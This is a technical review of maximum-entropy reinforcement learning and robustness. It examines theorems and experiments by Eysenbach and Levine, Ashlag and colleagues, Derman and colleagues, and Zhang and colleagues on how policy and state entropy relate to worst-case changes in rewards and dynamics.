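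A task with a constant reward shows that the omission matters. Suppose an episode lasts one step and always gives a reward of 1. The agent picks one of two actions at random, and either action leads to one of two states with equal probability. The pessimistic reward and the policy's entropy are each ln 2, so the theorem's lower bound is $e^{2\ln 2}=4$. But the return is 1 under any dynamics, and even with policy entropy added, the left side is only 1.69.

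The printed bound can hold here only if the robust set is empty. When the dynamics are unchanged, each of the four ratios equals 1, so the measure of change is ln 4, or 1.39, and any actual change makes it larger. With the limit on this measure set to ln 4 and the missing term restored, the lower bound is 4/4 = 1, which is exactly right.

In their proof, Eysenbach and Levine treat the original dynamics, those the agent trained in, as permitted for any positive ε. But with finitely many states and actions, and every next state possible, the robust set includes these dynamics only if ε is at least $T\log(|\mathcal A||\mathcal S|)$, where $|\mathcal A|$ and $|\mathcal S|$ are the numbers of actions and states.

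(A further slip in the proof is harmless. To drop the requirement that altered probabilities add up to one, the proof adds a correction that depends on the action and treats it as if it didn't. But dropping the requirement can only help the adversary, so the lower bound survives.)

Lemma 4.3 addresses the worry that ε might be close to zero. For discrete actions, and discrete states in the proof, it gives

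$$\varepsilon = T\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{H}_{\tilde p}[s'|s,a] + \mathcal{H}_\pi[a|s]\big] \ge T\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{H}_\pi[a|s]\big].$$

The derivation finds the worst Δ, assumes that it uses the whole budget, and solves for ε. The first term is the average of $-\log\tilde p$ over outcomes drawn from $p$. This is a cross-entropy, not the entropy of $\tilde p$, but it is still nonnegative. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that a more random policy has a larger robust set, and that raising the entropy coefficient enlarges it.

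However, a large budget means little without knowing how much of it each change uses. Any valid choice of dynamics uses at least $\log|\mathcal A|$ per step, because for each action the ratios add up to at least 1. Policy entropy is never more than $\log|\mathcal A|$, so the lemma's lower bound doesn't guarantee that the set contains any dynamics at all. In the two-action example the bound is 0.69, half of what the original dynamics use. The corrected bound supports the more modest conclusion that, for a given budget, more entropy raises the agent's guaranteed return, provided the average logarithm of the reward doesn't fall too much.

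### A shifted and noisier next state

Eysenbach and Levine work through an example where the state and the action are single numbers between −10 and 10. The next state is normally distributed with mean $As+Ba$ and standard deviation 1. The adversary shifts the mean by β and raises the standard deviation to √2. Integrating the ratio of the two densities gives a cost per step of

$$\tfrac12\beta^2 + \log\sqrt{8\pi} + \log 20.$$

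(The paper gives $\log(8\sqrt\pi)$ for the middle term, which is too large because of arithmetic errors.) The cost is 4.61 for β = 0 and 5.11 for β = 1. The robust set thus amounts to a limit on how far the adversary can push the next state.

The extra noise is essential. If the adversary shifts the mean by 1 without changing the standard deviation, the divergence is about 13.5 when the expected next state is 0, and it would be infinite if states were unbounded. A constant push, such as a steady wind, seems a more natural disturbance than a push with exactly the right amount of noise, but the theorem's guarantee covers it much less well. The original dynamics have a divergence of log 400, or 5.99, which is higher than that of the noisier dynamics with any shift up to about 1.66.

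The corrected bound also guarantees little return here. Even a policy that picks actions uniformly has an entropy of only log 20, or 3.00, and the next state adds 1.42. The total is 0.69, or log 2, less than β = 1 requires at every step. Each step therefore halves the guarantee, and after ten steps it is less than a thousandth of the undisturbed return. The shortfall is larger for a less random policy. The agent may do much better in practice, but the theorem wouldn't explain why.

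### Heavier bodies, new obstacles and a moving puck

Eysenbach and Levine changed the physics of simulated robots after training. In the first comparison, they changed the masses of three standard walking and running robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. They compared soft actor-critic with PR-MDP and NR-MDP, two methods built for robustness, in which a second player perturbs the actions or dynamics during training. They trained each method five times and ran each final policy for 30 episodes.

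With a large entropy coefficient, soft actor-critic did about as well as the purpose-built methods or better, and is considerably simpler. PR-MDP and NR-MDP build on an older algorithm, DDPG, so soft actor-critic's results could have come from its newer algorithm rather than from entropy. To check, Eysenbach and Levine gave PR-MDP and NR-MDP larger networks, a second value estimate or more exploration noise. These changes generally didn't help much, although PR-MDP with larger networks became the best method for a heavy Hopper.

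The pushing task tests the idea that a random policy can still take several routes. A robot arm learns to push a puck to a goal on an empty table. At test time, three blocks, each 3 cm wide, stand roughly across the middle of the direct path. The MaxEnt agent often got the puck around them, while the agent trained with standard reinforcement learning almost always hit them.

In a button-pressing task, the MaxEnt agent likewise used various poses and did better when the button appeared closer or farther away. Eysenbach and Levine describe this as moving the button, but according to their appendix they shifted only the position that the agent observed, so the task tested robustness to wrong observations rather than to changed dynamics.

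They also tested whether adding Gaussian noise to a standard agent's actions would work as well. In a navigation task, the agent starts near one corner of a plane and must reach the opposite corner without entering penalized regions. The MaxEnt agent acted almost deterministically near those regions and more randomly later on, where mistakes did little harm. It often got around a new L-shaped obstacle. The standard agent with added noise could also get past the obstacle, but only with noise that sent it into the penalized regions at other times.

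To test a change in the middle of an episode, the researchers moved the puck after 20 steps, in a random direction and by various distances. Without this disturbance, agents trained with different entropy coefficients all performed well. When the puck moved far, only the agent with the largest coefficient still performed well.

The peg-insertion experiment comes closest to the worst case that the theorem describes. A robot had to put a peg in a hole, and a search algorithm, CMA-ES, looked for the shift of the hole that hurt each agent's policy most. Both agents succeeded nearly every time after small shifts. Only the MaxEnt agent still solved the task at shifts of 1.5 and 2 cm, and neither agent solved it at larger shifts.

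### What the simulations tested

These results are encouraging for MaxEnt RL, but they barely test Theorem 4.2. The robot simulators compute one exact next state from the current state and action. With continuous states, such dynamics have an entropy of minus infinity, which violates the theorem's assumption. Any changed mass or moved object also makes the original outcome impossible, so the theorem's measure of the change is infinite. Adding noise to the simulator would not bring a solid obstacle within the changes the theorem covers, because the obstacle would still block some movements that used to be possible. The theorem also uses the logarithm of the reward, but the standard pushing task has negative rewards, which have no logarithm, and the agent trained on them directly.

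The comparisons also do not show how entropy helped. In the main text, Eysenbach and Levine name TD3 as the standard method for the pushing and button tasks. TD3 learns a deterministic policy and explores by adding noise to its actions. It also differs from soft actor-critic in how it trains its value estimates, so a better score for soft actor-critic could come from any of these differences.

According to the appendix, however, both agents in these two tasks used the same soft actor-critic code, with a tiny entropy coefficient for the standard agent. For pushing, it was 0.00001, compared with 0.01 for the MaxEnt agent. This makes the comparison much cleaner, but the agents still differ both in how they explored during training and in how randomly they act at test time. Running the trained MaxEnt agent with greedy actions would help to separate these effects.

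Some evidence suggests that entropy can help even without random actions at test time. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) examines the mode of an entropy-regularized policy (its most probable actions) in tasks with safety constraints. The most likely path keeps away from the constraints, and experiments confirmed that this makes the mode more robust to noise in the actions. An agent near a constraint has fewer safe actions left and so less entropy to collect later, so the entropy term favors keeping its distance. Because this benefit comes from where the agent goes, it would remain if the agent switched to greedy actions.

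The setup of an evaluation can also exaggerate the advantage of randomness. In the pushing task, all 100 test episodes began from the same state, to reduce variance. A nearly deterministic agent therefore repeats almost the same route 100 times, and its success depends largely on where the experimenters put the blocks. The random agent spreads its attempts over several routes and gets an intermediate score almost wherever the blocks are. This is an advantage when an adversary picks the location, but when the location is random, the deterministic agent could do as well on average.

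Eysenbach and Levine emphasize that only relatively large entropy coefficients made agents robust. What counts as large depends on the scale of the rewards. A large coefficient was 0.01 for pushing the puck and 10 for pressing the button, so neither is a useful default for another task.

Raising the entropy coefficient can also reduce robustness. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests of agents controlling two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, from noisy observations. In both systems, raising the coefficient to an intermediate value made performance less sensitive to the noise. Beyond that value, robustness kept improving for Lorenz but got worse for Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, particularly at the highest coefficient.

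### Why the penalty has to depend on rewards

For changed rewards, policy entropy gives the worst-case return exactly once the budget is right. For changed dynamics there is only a lower bound, and Ashlag and colleagues proved that no better choice of robust set can turn it into an equality. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns any regularizer $\Omega(\pi,p)$ that depends only on the policy and the nominal dynamics and isn't zero everywhere. No robust set that is itself defined by the policy and the nominal dynamics satisfies

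$$\min_{\tilde p\in\tilde{\mathcal P}(p,\pi)}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[R] = \mathbb{E}_p[R] + \Omega(\pi,p)$$

for every reward function. The proof takes two lines. If every action in every state pays the same amount, the return doesn't depend on the dynamics, so the two expected returns are equal and Ω must be zero. Since Ω doesn't depend on the reward, it is then zero for all other rewards as well.

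The theorem applies to policy entropy, state entropy and any combination of them. It doesn't rule out lower bounds, and an entropy-regularized policy can still happen to be the best one for a particular reward and set of dynamics. But the theorem shows why a general formula has to take rewards into account. Suppose an adversary can redirect the agent from one state to another. This does no harm if both states are worth 10, but it reduces the agent's reward if the second is worth 0, even though the policy's entropy is the same in both cases.

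Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, had already found a regularizer that depends on values. Their adversary can change the rewards in a state by a vector of length at most $\rho_r$ and the transition probabilities by one of length at most $\rho_p$. The worst-case value $v$ of a policy then satisfies

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\big] - \|\pi(\cdot|s)\|\,\big(\rho_r+\gamma\rho_p\|v\|\big).$$

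The length $\|\pi(\cdot|s)\|$ is 1 for a deterministic choice and 0.5 for a uniform choice among four actions. More random policies therefore receive a smaller penalty, as they do under entropy regularization. But the part of the penalty that comes from the dynamics also grows with the size of the values. The formula is exact, which makes it stronger in this respect than Eysenbach and Levine's bound, which Derman and colleagues criticize as a weak form of duality.

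However, this regularizer fails the constant-reward test. If every step gives a reward of 1, the values and the penalty are both positive, although no real change in the dynamics could lower the return. This happens because the adversary's altered "probabilities" don't have to add up to 1, so it can lower the return by removing some of the probability, as if the agent sometimes ended up nowhere. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, note that Kumar and colleagues later required proper probabilities, which makes the policies less conservative but takes more computation.

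The changes the method covers must also be small. Its calculations are guaranteed to converge only if $\rho_p$ is less than $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{|\mathcal S|})$, which is about 0.001 when γ = 0.99 and there are 100 states.

Its main advantage is speed, because it only requires computing the length of a vector, whereas ordinary robust planning searches for the adversary's best move at every update. On a five-by-five grid, Derman and colleagues used it to find a robust policy in 0.03 seconds, while a standard robust method took 118.6 seconds with the same planning scheme.

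Derman and colleagues then extended the method to agents that learn from experience and tested it on three simple control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link arm and driving an underpowered car up a hill. After training, they changed physical properties such as gravity, in some tests abruptly at step 20 of an episode. Their method generally performed about as well as the slower robust method and better than ordinary learning, though all three did about equally well when the mass of the pole changed.

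A deterministic policy was optimal for these agents because the learning version gives the adversary a separate budget for each action in each state, so spreading choices over several actions doesn't dilute the adversary's changes. If all the actions in a state share one budget, the optimal policy may have to be random. Whether randomness protects an agent from changed dynamics therefore depends on what the adversary may do, even when the regularizer is exact.

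### Wrong observations instead of changed dynamics

More recent work on regularization often deals with errors in what the agent observes. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) studies an adversary that shifts each sensor reading by a limited amount. The physics stay the same, but the agent chooses its actions based on an incorrect state. A natural remedy is to penalize policies whose action probabilities change sharply in response to small changes in the observation.

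Let $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ be the policy's behavior under the most damaging observations. Andam and colleagues prove that the loss of return is at most

$$\frac{2\max|r|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\text{wc}})\big],$$

where $D_{\text{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities. Entropy doesn't appear in this bound. A deterministic policy that ignores small changes in its observations has no loss at all, and neither does a uniformly random one. The constant is large, however. With γ = 0.99, the bound only improves on the largest loss that is possible anyway if the average distance is below 0.01.

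Like the entropy coefficient, the weight on the penalty has to suit the task, so Andam and colleagues adjust it during training, raising it whenever the estimated loss exceeds a chosen tolerance. They tested each method against 2,328 trained attackers per robot, grouped into three kinds of attack, and reported the lowest of the three returns. For Walker2d, a fixed weight gave a return of 6,129 without an attack and 401 under the worst kind, while the adjusted weight gave 5,763 and 3,866. For Hopper, the fixed weight did slightly better under attack, with a return of 1,129 compared with 1,074 for the adjusted weight.

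## State entropy and blocked paths in grid worlds and pushing tasks

A wall across an agent's usual route changes only a small part of the environment. Minor corrections along that route won't get the agent past the wall, so it needs a different route.

Random actions don't readily produce different routes because they tend to cancel out. Suppose an agent crosses a room in 100 steps, and at each step it drifts one cell left with probability 0.1 and one cell right with probability 0.1. It typically ends up about 4.5 cells to one side, or less if its policy steers it back toward the best path. To get around a large obstacle, it would have to drift the same way many times. The state-entropy agent in the two-corridor example keeps both routes in use with a single random choice at the junction.

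In work presented at NeurIPS 2025, Ashlag and colleagues proved guarantees for agents that receive a bonus for state entropy and tested such agents on blocked paths.

### The guarantee for changed rewards

Their Theorem 3.1 is the counterpart of the reward theorem for policy entropy, with states in place of actions. Let $\Delta(s)$ be the amount the adversary takes off the reward in state $s$, averaged over the actions the policy takes there, and let $S$ be the number of states. The robust set contains the rewards that satisfy

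$$\alpha\log\Big(\frac1S\sum_s e^{\Delta(s)/\alpha}\Big)\le\varepsilon,$$

and the worst average reward per step within it is exactly

$$\min_{\tilde r}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde r]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]+\alpha\big(H(d_\pi)-\log S\big)-\varepsilon.$$

The proof uses the same duality between entropy and log-sum-exp. The worst-case reward in a state is lower than the original by $\alpha\log(S\,d_\pi(s))+\varepsilon$. As with policy entropy, the printed formula omits the $\alpha\log S$ term. Ignoring the budget $\varepsilon$, the adversary lowers rewards in states the agent visits more often than average and raises them in the others.

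The same two ten-cell corridors have 20 cells in total, ignoring the junction. An agent that always takes corridor A spends a tenth of its time in each of that corridor's cells, twice the average share. Even with a budget of zero, the adversary can bring the loss in each of those cells as close as it likes to α ln 2 by placing huge rewards in the corridor that the agent never enters. An agent that uses both corridors equally loses nothing. This guarantee is the same whether the agent walks or hops, and a deterministic policy can get it in full by visiting all states equally.

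Ashlag and colleagues call the adversary for policy entropy locally informed, because the changes it makes in a state depend only on the action probabilities there. The adversary for state entropy is globally informed, because it uses the agent's whole pattern of state visits.

### From the largest cut to the average cut

Theorem 3.2 describes how the set changes with the coefficient when the budget ε stays the same. The set grows as α grows. As α approaches zero, the rule becomes

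$$\max_s \Delta(s)\le\varepsilon,$$

so no state's reward may fall by more than ε. As α goes to infinity, it becomes

$$\frac1S\sum_s\Delta(s)\le\varepsilon,$$

which limits only the average cut. The adversary can then concentrate its cuts in a few places. (One step in the printed proof applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction. But the derivative of the left side of the rule with respect to α is minus a KL divergence, which is never positive, so the theorem holds.)

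The paper illustrates this with two states that pay 1 and 0, and a budget of 0.5. The sizes of the possible cuts follow from the formula:

| α | Limit on the cut in state 1 | Raise needed in state 2 if state 1 loses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0.50 | Not allowed |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | Not allowed |
| 1 | 1.19 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 7.43 | 0.03 |
| Approaching infinity | None | 0 |

Ashlag and colleagues call the two extremes $\ell_\infty$-like and $\ell_1$-like, after the norms that measure a change by its largest absolute entry and by the sum of its absolute entries. The $\ell_1$ comparison is loose because increases offset decreases here. In the limit, an adversary could take 100 from one state and give 99 to the other.

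*SEMDICE* (2025), which presents a method for maximizing state entropy, makes a related argument about agents that can continue training after the reward is known. It considers an agent that is penalized for moving its state distribution away from the one it learned in pretraining. If an adversary chooses the reward, the best pretrained distribution is uniform, so each state in the paper's three-state example has probability one third. The agents in Ashlag and colleagues' tests have no such second phase of training.

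### The guarantee for changed dynamics

Theorem 3.3 concerns altered dynamics $\tilde p$. Let $d$ be the agent's state distribution under the nominal dynamics and $\tilde d$ its distribution under the altered ones. If rewards are positive and

$$\alpha\log\Big(\frac1S\sum_s\Big(\frac{d(s)}{\tilde d(s)}\Big)^{1/\alpha}\Big)\le\varepsilon,$$

then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}[r]\ge\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log r]+\alpha\big(H(d)-\log S\big)-\varepsilon\Big).$$

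The proof follows Eysenbach and Levine's. Importance weights and Jensen's inequality turn the altered dynamics into a reduction of $\log(d/\tilde d)$ in the reward, and Theorem 3.1 then bounds the effect of that reduction. This version improves on theirs because it measures a change in dynamics by its effect on where the agent goes, and because unchanged dynamics use none of the budget, since every ratio is 1.

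Suppose a fault sends the two-corridor agent through A in three out of four runs instead of half. At α = 1, this requires a budget of ln(4/3), or about 0.29, which lowers the guarantee by a quarter. If every step gives a reward of 1, the guarantee is 0.75 but the agent still receives 1, so the bound holds but is not tight.

When an obstacle blocks a corridor, however, the agent no longer reaches the cells beyond it, so $\tilde d(s)$ is zero there, the ratio is infinite, and no budget covers the change. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the kind of obstacle that motivates the paper, at least when the obstacle cuts the agent off completely from a state it used to visit. The theorem still supports the general idea that visiting states evenly helps when a change shifts visits from some states to others.

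Adding policy entropy with the same coefficient leaves the robust set as it was, because the ratio $d(s)/\tilde d(s)$ is the same for every action in a state. But the exponent in the lower bound gains the term

$$\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_s[\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s))]-\log A\big),$$

which is never positive. For a deterministic policy with three actions and α = 1, the new bound is a third of the old one. Only for a uniformly random policy are the two bounds equal.

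It is easy to read too much into this comparison, because both bounds hold for the same policy, and its actual worst-case return doesn't depend on which bound one computes. Ashlag and colleagues also note that policy entropy often helped in their experiments, and their impossibility theorem rules out an exact formula for changed dynamics with either kind of entropy.

### Estimating state entropy from distances

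In a small grid, a program can count visits. A robot's position is a list of real numbers that almost never repeats exactly, so counting doesn't work. The usual alternative is to look at how far apart the visited states are. If a state's $k$-th nearest neighbor among the sampled states is far away, the agent rarely visits that region. For $N$ sampled states $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the entropy estimate is, up to constants that don't affect the comparison of policies,

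$$\hat H\propto\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log\big\|x_i-x_i^{(k)}\big\|,$$

where $x_i^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbor of $x_i$.

Each state contributes one term to the sum, so the estimate divides naturally into a bonus for each state. This is an intrinsic reward, a reward that the training program adds to the one from the task:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_i)=\log\big(\|y_i-y_i^{(k)}\|+1\big).$$

$y_i$ can be the state, a learned encoding of it or a few chosen features. Adding 1 keeps the bonus from becoming negative when two states are very close. If an agent visits the points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 3 on a line and $k$ is 1, the bonus is 0.10 at each of the first three points and 1.34 at the last. After many visits near 3, the bonus there shrinks.

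The agent then trains on the task reward plus the coefficient times this bonus, so the method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. Ashlag and colleagues start with a high coefficient and gradually lower it to its final value. They also discount the bonus over an episode. A stronger discount helped in tasks where the episode continues after the agent has finished, because the agent could otherwise keep collecting bonuses by wandering.

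### Walls, scattered blocks and a moved goal

The first experiments used MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The agent starts at the top left of an empty 8-by-8 grid and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom right. It can step forward, turn left or turn right. Ashlag and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, using no entropy bonus, a policy-entropy bonus, or bonuses for both policy and state entropy. For state entropy, they used the agent's position and direction as features.

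For each kind of bonus, they chose the largest coefficient that lowered performance in the nominal environment by less than 5%. They trained each version with 25 random seeds, evaluated each policy for 200 episodes, and plotted 96% confidence bounds. They show the success rate for different time limits as curves and give no numbers, so only the order of the results is clear.

| Change at test time | Result |
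|---|---|
| A wall of up to six cells in a random column | State entropy clearly best |
| Seven single blocks at random locations | Both bonuses better than none, policy entropy slightly ahead |
| Goal at a random location | Policy entropy better than none, state entropy better still |

The length of the detour may explain this pattern. An agent can pass a single block with one or two extra moves, which some randomness in its actions can produce. A long wall requires a large detour, which an agent is more likely to make if it has learned to reach the goal from many parts of the grid. The state-entropy agent also did well with scattered blocks, where its extra bonus did little or no harm.

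When the goal moved, the advantage of state entropy was largest if the new location was far from the old one. Theorem 3.1 formally covers this change. In a grid of 64 cells with α = 1, moving a reward of 1 from one cell to another requires a budget of only 0.017. But the guarantee is uninformative for an agent that follows a single 15-cell route. Its state entropy is 1.45 nats below the maximum and its average reward is at most 1/15 per step, so the guaranteed minimum reward is negative, even though rewards in this task are never negative. The benefit more likely comes from the agent reaching the goal by chance.

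The dynamics theorem does not explain the wall result any better. Besides the problem with unreachable cells, the reward is zero everywhere except at the goal. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the lower bound is zero.

### The pushing task again

The second set of experiments repeats Eysenbach and Levine's obstacle test, in which a robot arm has to push a puck past three blocks that were not there in training and form a barrier about 13 cm long. An episode succeeds if the puck ends less than 0.1 from the goal. Ashlag and colleagues again used 25 seeds and 200 episodes per policy, this time with PPO. The state-entropy agent often pushed the puck around the barrier and succeeded substantially more often than the other two.

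The policy-entropy agent did poorly here, although Eysenbach and Levine's MaxEnt agent had often succeeded in a nearly identical test. The training algorithm may explain much of the difference. Eysenbach and Levine used soft actor-critic, which rewards future entropy, while the usual entropy bonus in PPO affects only the current choice. The 5% rule may also have kept the policy-entropy coefficient too low, since Eysenbach and Levine found that only relatively large coefficients made agents robust. Random pushes can easily reduce reward at every step, whereas choosing between two equally good routes doesn't reduce it at all. The comparison fairly tests how much robustness each bonus provides for a small loss of performance, but it doesn't show that MaxEnt RL in general fails at this task.

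The state-entropy agent also benefited from how the researchers computed its entropy. They used only the puck's position, so the agent earned a bonus for moving the puck to many places, which is the kind of variety that helps when there is a barrier on the table. Entropy over the arm's joint angles might have rewarded waving the arm instead. Users of state entropy must therefore guess which features should vary, a choice that policy entropy doesn't require.

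Also, as in the earlier test, every episode began from the same state, which favors agents that vary their route.

Raising the state-entropy coefficient improved success with the barrier in place, until success plateaued. Ashlag and colleagues connect this to Theorem 3.2, in which the robust set grows toward a limit as α increases. The connection is loose because the theorem concerns changes to the reward.

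### Training without policy entropy

The state-entropy agents also received a policy-entropy bonus, which could explain some of their success. Dropping that bonus from the start made training unstable, with large differences in nominal performance. Ashlag and colleagues therefore trained a policy with both bonuses, then continued for another 2 million steps with only the state-entropy bonus.

This agent's policy entropy dropped considerably, but its return and state entropy did not. It also coped with the perturbed environment about as well as the agent that kept both bonuses. This is some of the paper's best evidence that robustness comes from the variety of routes, which an agent can maintain by choosing randomly at a few points and acting predictably elsewhere. The result doesn't show whether an agent could find those routes without policy entropy early in training.

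### Too few rollouts

A rollout is one run of the current policy, recorded for training. Ashlag and colleagues found that state entropy needs more rollouts per estimate than they consider typical for standard reinforcement learning, and they offer two explanations.

One is statistical, because with $D$-dimensional features and $n$ rollouts, the error of the nearest-neighbor estimate shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/D}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for estimates of return or policy entropy. With ten dimensions, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many rollouts instead of four times as many. In the pushing task, however, the features are just the puck's two coordinates, so the two rates are the same and a slower rate can't explain the results.

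The other explanation is that a small sample changes which behavior earns the bonus. The paper's example is a 2-by-6 grid with a reward only at the goal. If the program estimates state entropy from one rollout at a time, the highest-scoring path is a long one that visits as many cells as possible before the goal.

For example, suppose the start and the goal are at opposite ends of the top row. One agent chooses at random between going straight along the top row and taking a detour down, along the bottom row and back up. Another always zigzags through all 12 cells.

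| Behavior | Moves | Average entropy of one rollout | Entropy of many rollouts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes, each half the time | 5 or 7 | 1.94 | 2.44 |
| One zigzag | 11 | 2.48 | 2.48 |

Measured over single rollouts, the zigzag agent's state entropy is 0.55 nats higher than the two-route agent's, which can outweigh the penalty for its extra moves. Measured over many rollouts together, the difference is only 0.04 nats, and a slight preference for reaching the goal quickly makes the two-route agent better. If an obstacle then blocks a cell in the middle of the grid, the zigzag agent always fails if it keeps to its path, while the two-route agent fails half the time.

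Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) draw the underlying distinction in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, between the entropy of an agent's visits averaged over many runs and the average entropy of its visits within one run. In their example, an agent starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. A memoryless policy can do no better than choose a room at random each time it is in the middle, so it enters the same room twice in half of its runs, even though it covers both rooms equally over many runs. An agent that remembers the first room can go to the other one next.

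Mutti and colleagues proved that when only a single run counts, some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal, while the best memoryless policy can be worse. Finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it is unlikely to exist. The agents in the pushing task had memory through their recurrent networks, so they could in principle learn one long, predictable path.

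*Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (2023) deliberately maximizes entropy within a single run, and its illustration shows an agent that passes through every state once in 15 steps. Such a path is a good way to search an unfamiliar place, but it doesn't keep a second route in use.

To measure the effect in the pushing task, Ashlag and colleagues kept the batch at 32 rollouts but divided it into smaller groups, computed the bonus within each group and retuned the coefficient for each group size. With groups of four, state entropy no longer had a clear advantage over policy entropy, because its confidence bounds included policy entropy's average. They conclude that state entropy can even do worse with few rollouts, but these overlapping results don't establish that.

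Nominal performance hardly changed with the group size, so a developer who looked only at training results would not notice that the agent had lost its robustness.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni compute an exploration policy without rollouts. Their method, EVE, repeatedly solves an equation that balances the flow of visits into and out of each state-action pair. In a small grid with a cliff that returns the agent to the start, EVE came close to the maximum possible entropy and needed fewer iterations than rollout-based methods.

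That would avoid the sampling problem, but EVE needs deterministic dynamics and a model of them, including which states and actions lead into each state. The experiment shows that an agent can obtain even coverage more efficiently, but it had no task reward and no change between training and test, so it didn't test how well that coverage would transfer.

Liu and colleagues borrowed the moved-goal test for Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target. They trained agents with a policy-entropy bonus, then moved the target by various distances. Their method, which replaces equivalent rewards with a single representative, earned a higher return than the ordinary entropy-regularized agent at every distance. Its return was already higher before the target moved (−4.88 compared with −5.98), so the higher returns afterwards are not by themselves evidence of better transfer. Liu and colleagues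 extended the exact reward guarantee to their grouped rewards for policy entropy and KL penalties, but not for state entropy, and none of their agents received a state-entropy bonus.

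## Quadrotor and vehicle control, where entropy leads to worse policies

The agents in the wall and obstacle tests had all learned their training task before anything changed, but some MaxEnt agents don't learn theirs. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) compared soft actor-critic (SAC) with proximal policy optimization (PPO) and found that SAC did worse on several simulated vehicles and robots, even when training and test conditions were the same. They attribute this to the entropy bonus and use a two-step toy problem to show how it can mislead an agent.

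### A good state worth less than a hopeless one

Both actions in the toy problem are numbers between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a hopeless one. In the good state, a second action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, and any other earns −20. In the hopeless state, every action earns −1. The discount factor is 0.99 and the entropy coefficient α is 1.

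The soft value of a state with continuous actions is $\alpha\log\int e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}\,da$. For the two states this gives

$$V_{\text{good}}=\log\big(0.2\,e^{1}+1.8\,e^{-20}\big)=-0.609,\qquad V_{\text{hopeless}}=\log\big(2\,e^{-1}\big)=-0.307.$$

Discounted by one step, they are worth −0.603 and −0.304 to an agent choosing its first action. The hopeless state looks better.

The good state's value is low because success there requires precision. Keeping to a tenth of the action range reduces entropy by ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which at α = 1 outweighs the 2-point difference in reward. The −20 penalty has almost no effect, because a MaxEnt agent in the good state would miss the narrow interval less than once in 100 million tries.

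The exact MaxEnt policy picks the wrong half of the range 57% of the time and earns −0.15 on average, when it could have earned 1. More training wouldn't help, because this policy is the optimum of the MaxEnt objective. SAC can only represent bell-shaped policies, which lose even more entropy when they have to stay inside a narrow interval. It learned a policy centered on the wrong half. PPO, which Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned to choose the correct half.

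The theorem on changed rewards also helps explain the MaxEnt agent's choice. An adversary with a budget of zero can cut the reward in the narrow interval by up to 2.30, provided it raises the rewards of the other actions enough. The good state therefore guarantees only −1.30, while the hopeless state guarantees −1. The agent chooses the hopeless state, giving up reward to protect itself against a change that does not occur.

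This outcome depends heavily on the entropy coefficient. Below about 0.87, the good state has the higher soft value. At 0.2, the value Zhang and colleagues used in their control experiments, the odds in favor of the good state are about 2,000 to 1. They prove that for any positive coefficient, some choice of rewards creates a trap. But at 0.2, if the reward for success stays at 1, the "hopeless" state would need a reward above 0.54 to become a trap, so choosing it would reduce the reward by less than half a point.

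### Adding traps to any task

Zhang and colleagues generalize the toy problem with what they call the entropic bifurcation extension. It takes any task with continuous actions and a state $s$ where the agent is to be misled, and inserts a checkpoint between $s$ and each state that can follow it. At a checkpoint, actions in one interval take the agent to the original next state, and actions in another lead to a dead end. Continuing earns a small reward that makes up for the one-step delay. As long as the dead ends are worth less than continuing, an ordinary agent always continues, so its best policy and return stay the same.

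For a MaxEnt agent, the soft value of a checkpoint is

$$\alpha\log\big(w_1e^{Q_1/\alpha}+w_2e^{Q_2/\alpha}\big),$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the widths of the two intervals and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the values of continuing and of the dead end. A narrow interval for continuing lowers the soft value, and a wide interval for a slightly worse dead end raises it. One can therefore pick a policy for $s$, work out which checkpoint values would make the softmax produce it, and set the widths and dead-end rewards to match. The soft value of $s$ itself can stay the same, so the policy in other states doesn't change.

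Under Theorem 5.5, the MaxEnt policy in $s$ can become any distribution over actions. Repeating the construction in every state can lower the MaxEnt policy's return to that of the worst policy in the original task without changing the best achievable return.

(The theorem is a little too broad as stated. Two actions with the same reward and the same next states always have equal soft values, so no checkpoint can make the agent prefer one to the other. If each action leads to its own next state, the argument works.)

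The construction shows that, with continuous actions, a MaxEnt policy has no general guarantee of a return close to the best. It doesn't show that ordinary tasks contain such traps, and some of the traps it allows are extreme. Suppose the two states after $s$ are worth 10 and 0, and every action at the checkpoint before the worse state lets the agent continue. The agent then prefers the worse state only if the fraction of actions that let it continue at the other checkpoint is below $e^{-10/\alpha}$. This threshold is about 1 in 22,000 at α = 1, and about 1 in $5\times10^{21}$ at α = 0.2.

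Traps are more plausible when a task requires moderate precision for a long time. If a quadrotor has to keep each of its four rotor speeds within a tenth of its range, its policy has 9.2 nats less entropy per step than a random policy. At α = 0.2, that reduces the entropy bonus by 1.8 points per step, or 184 over 100 steps.

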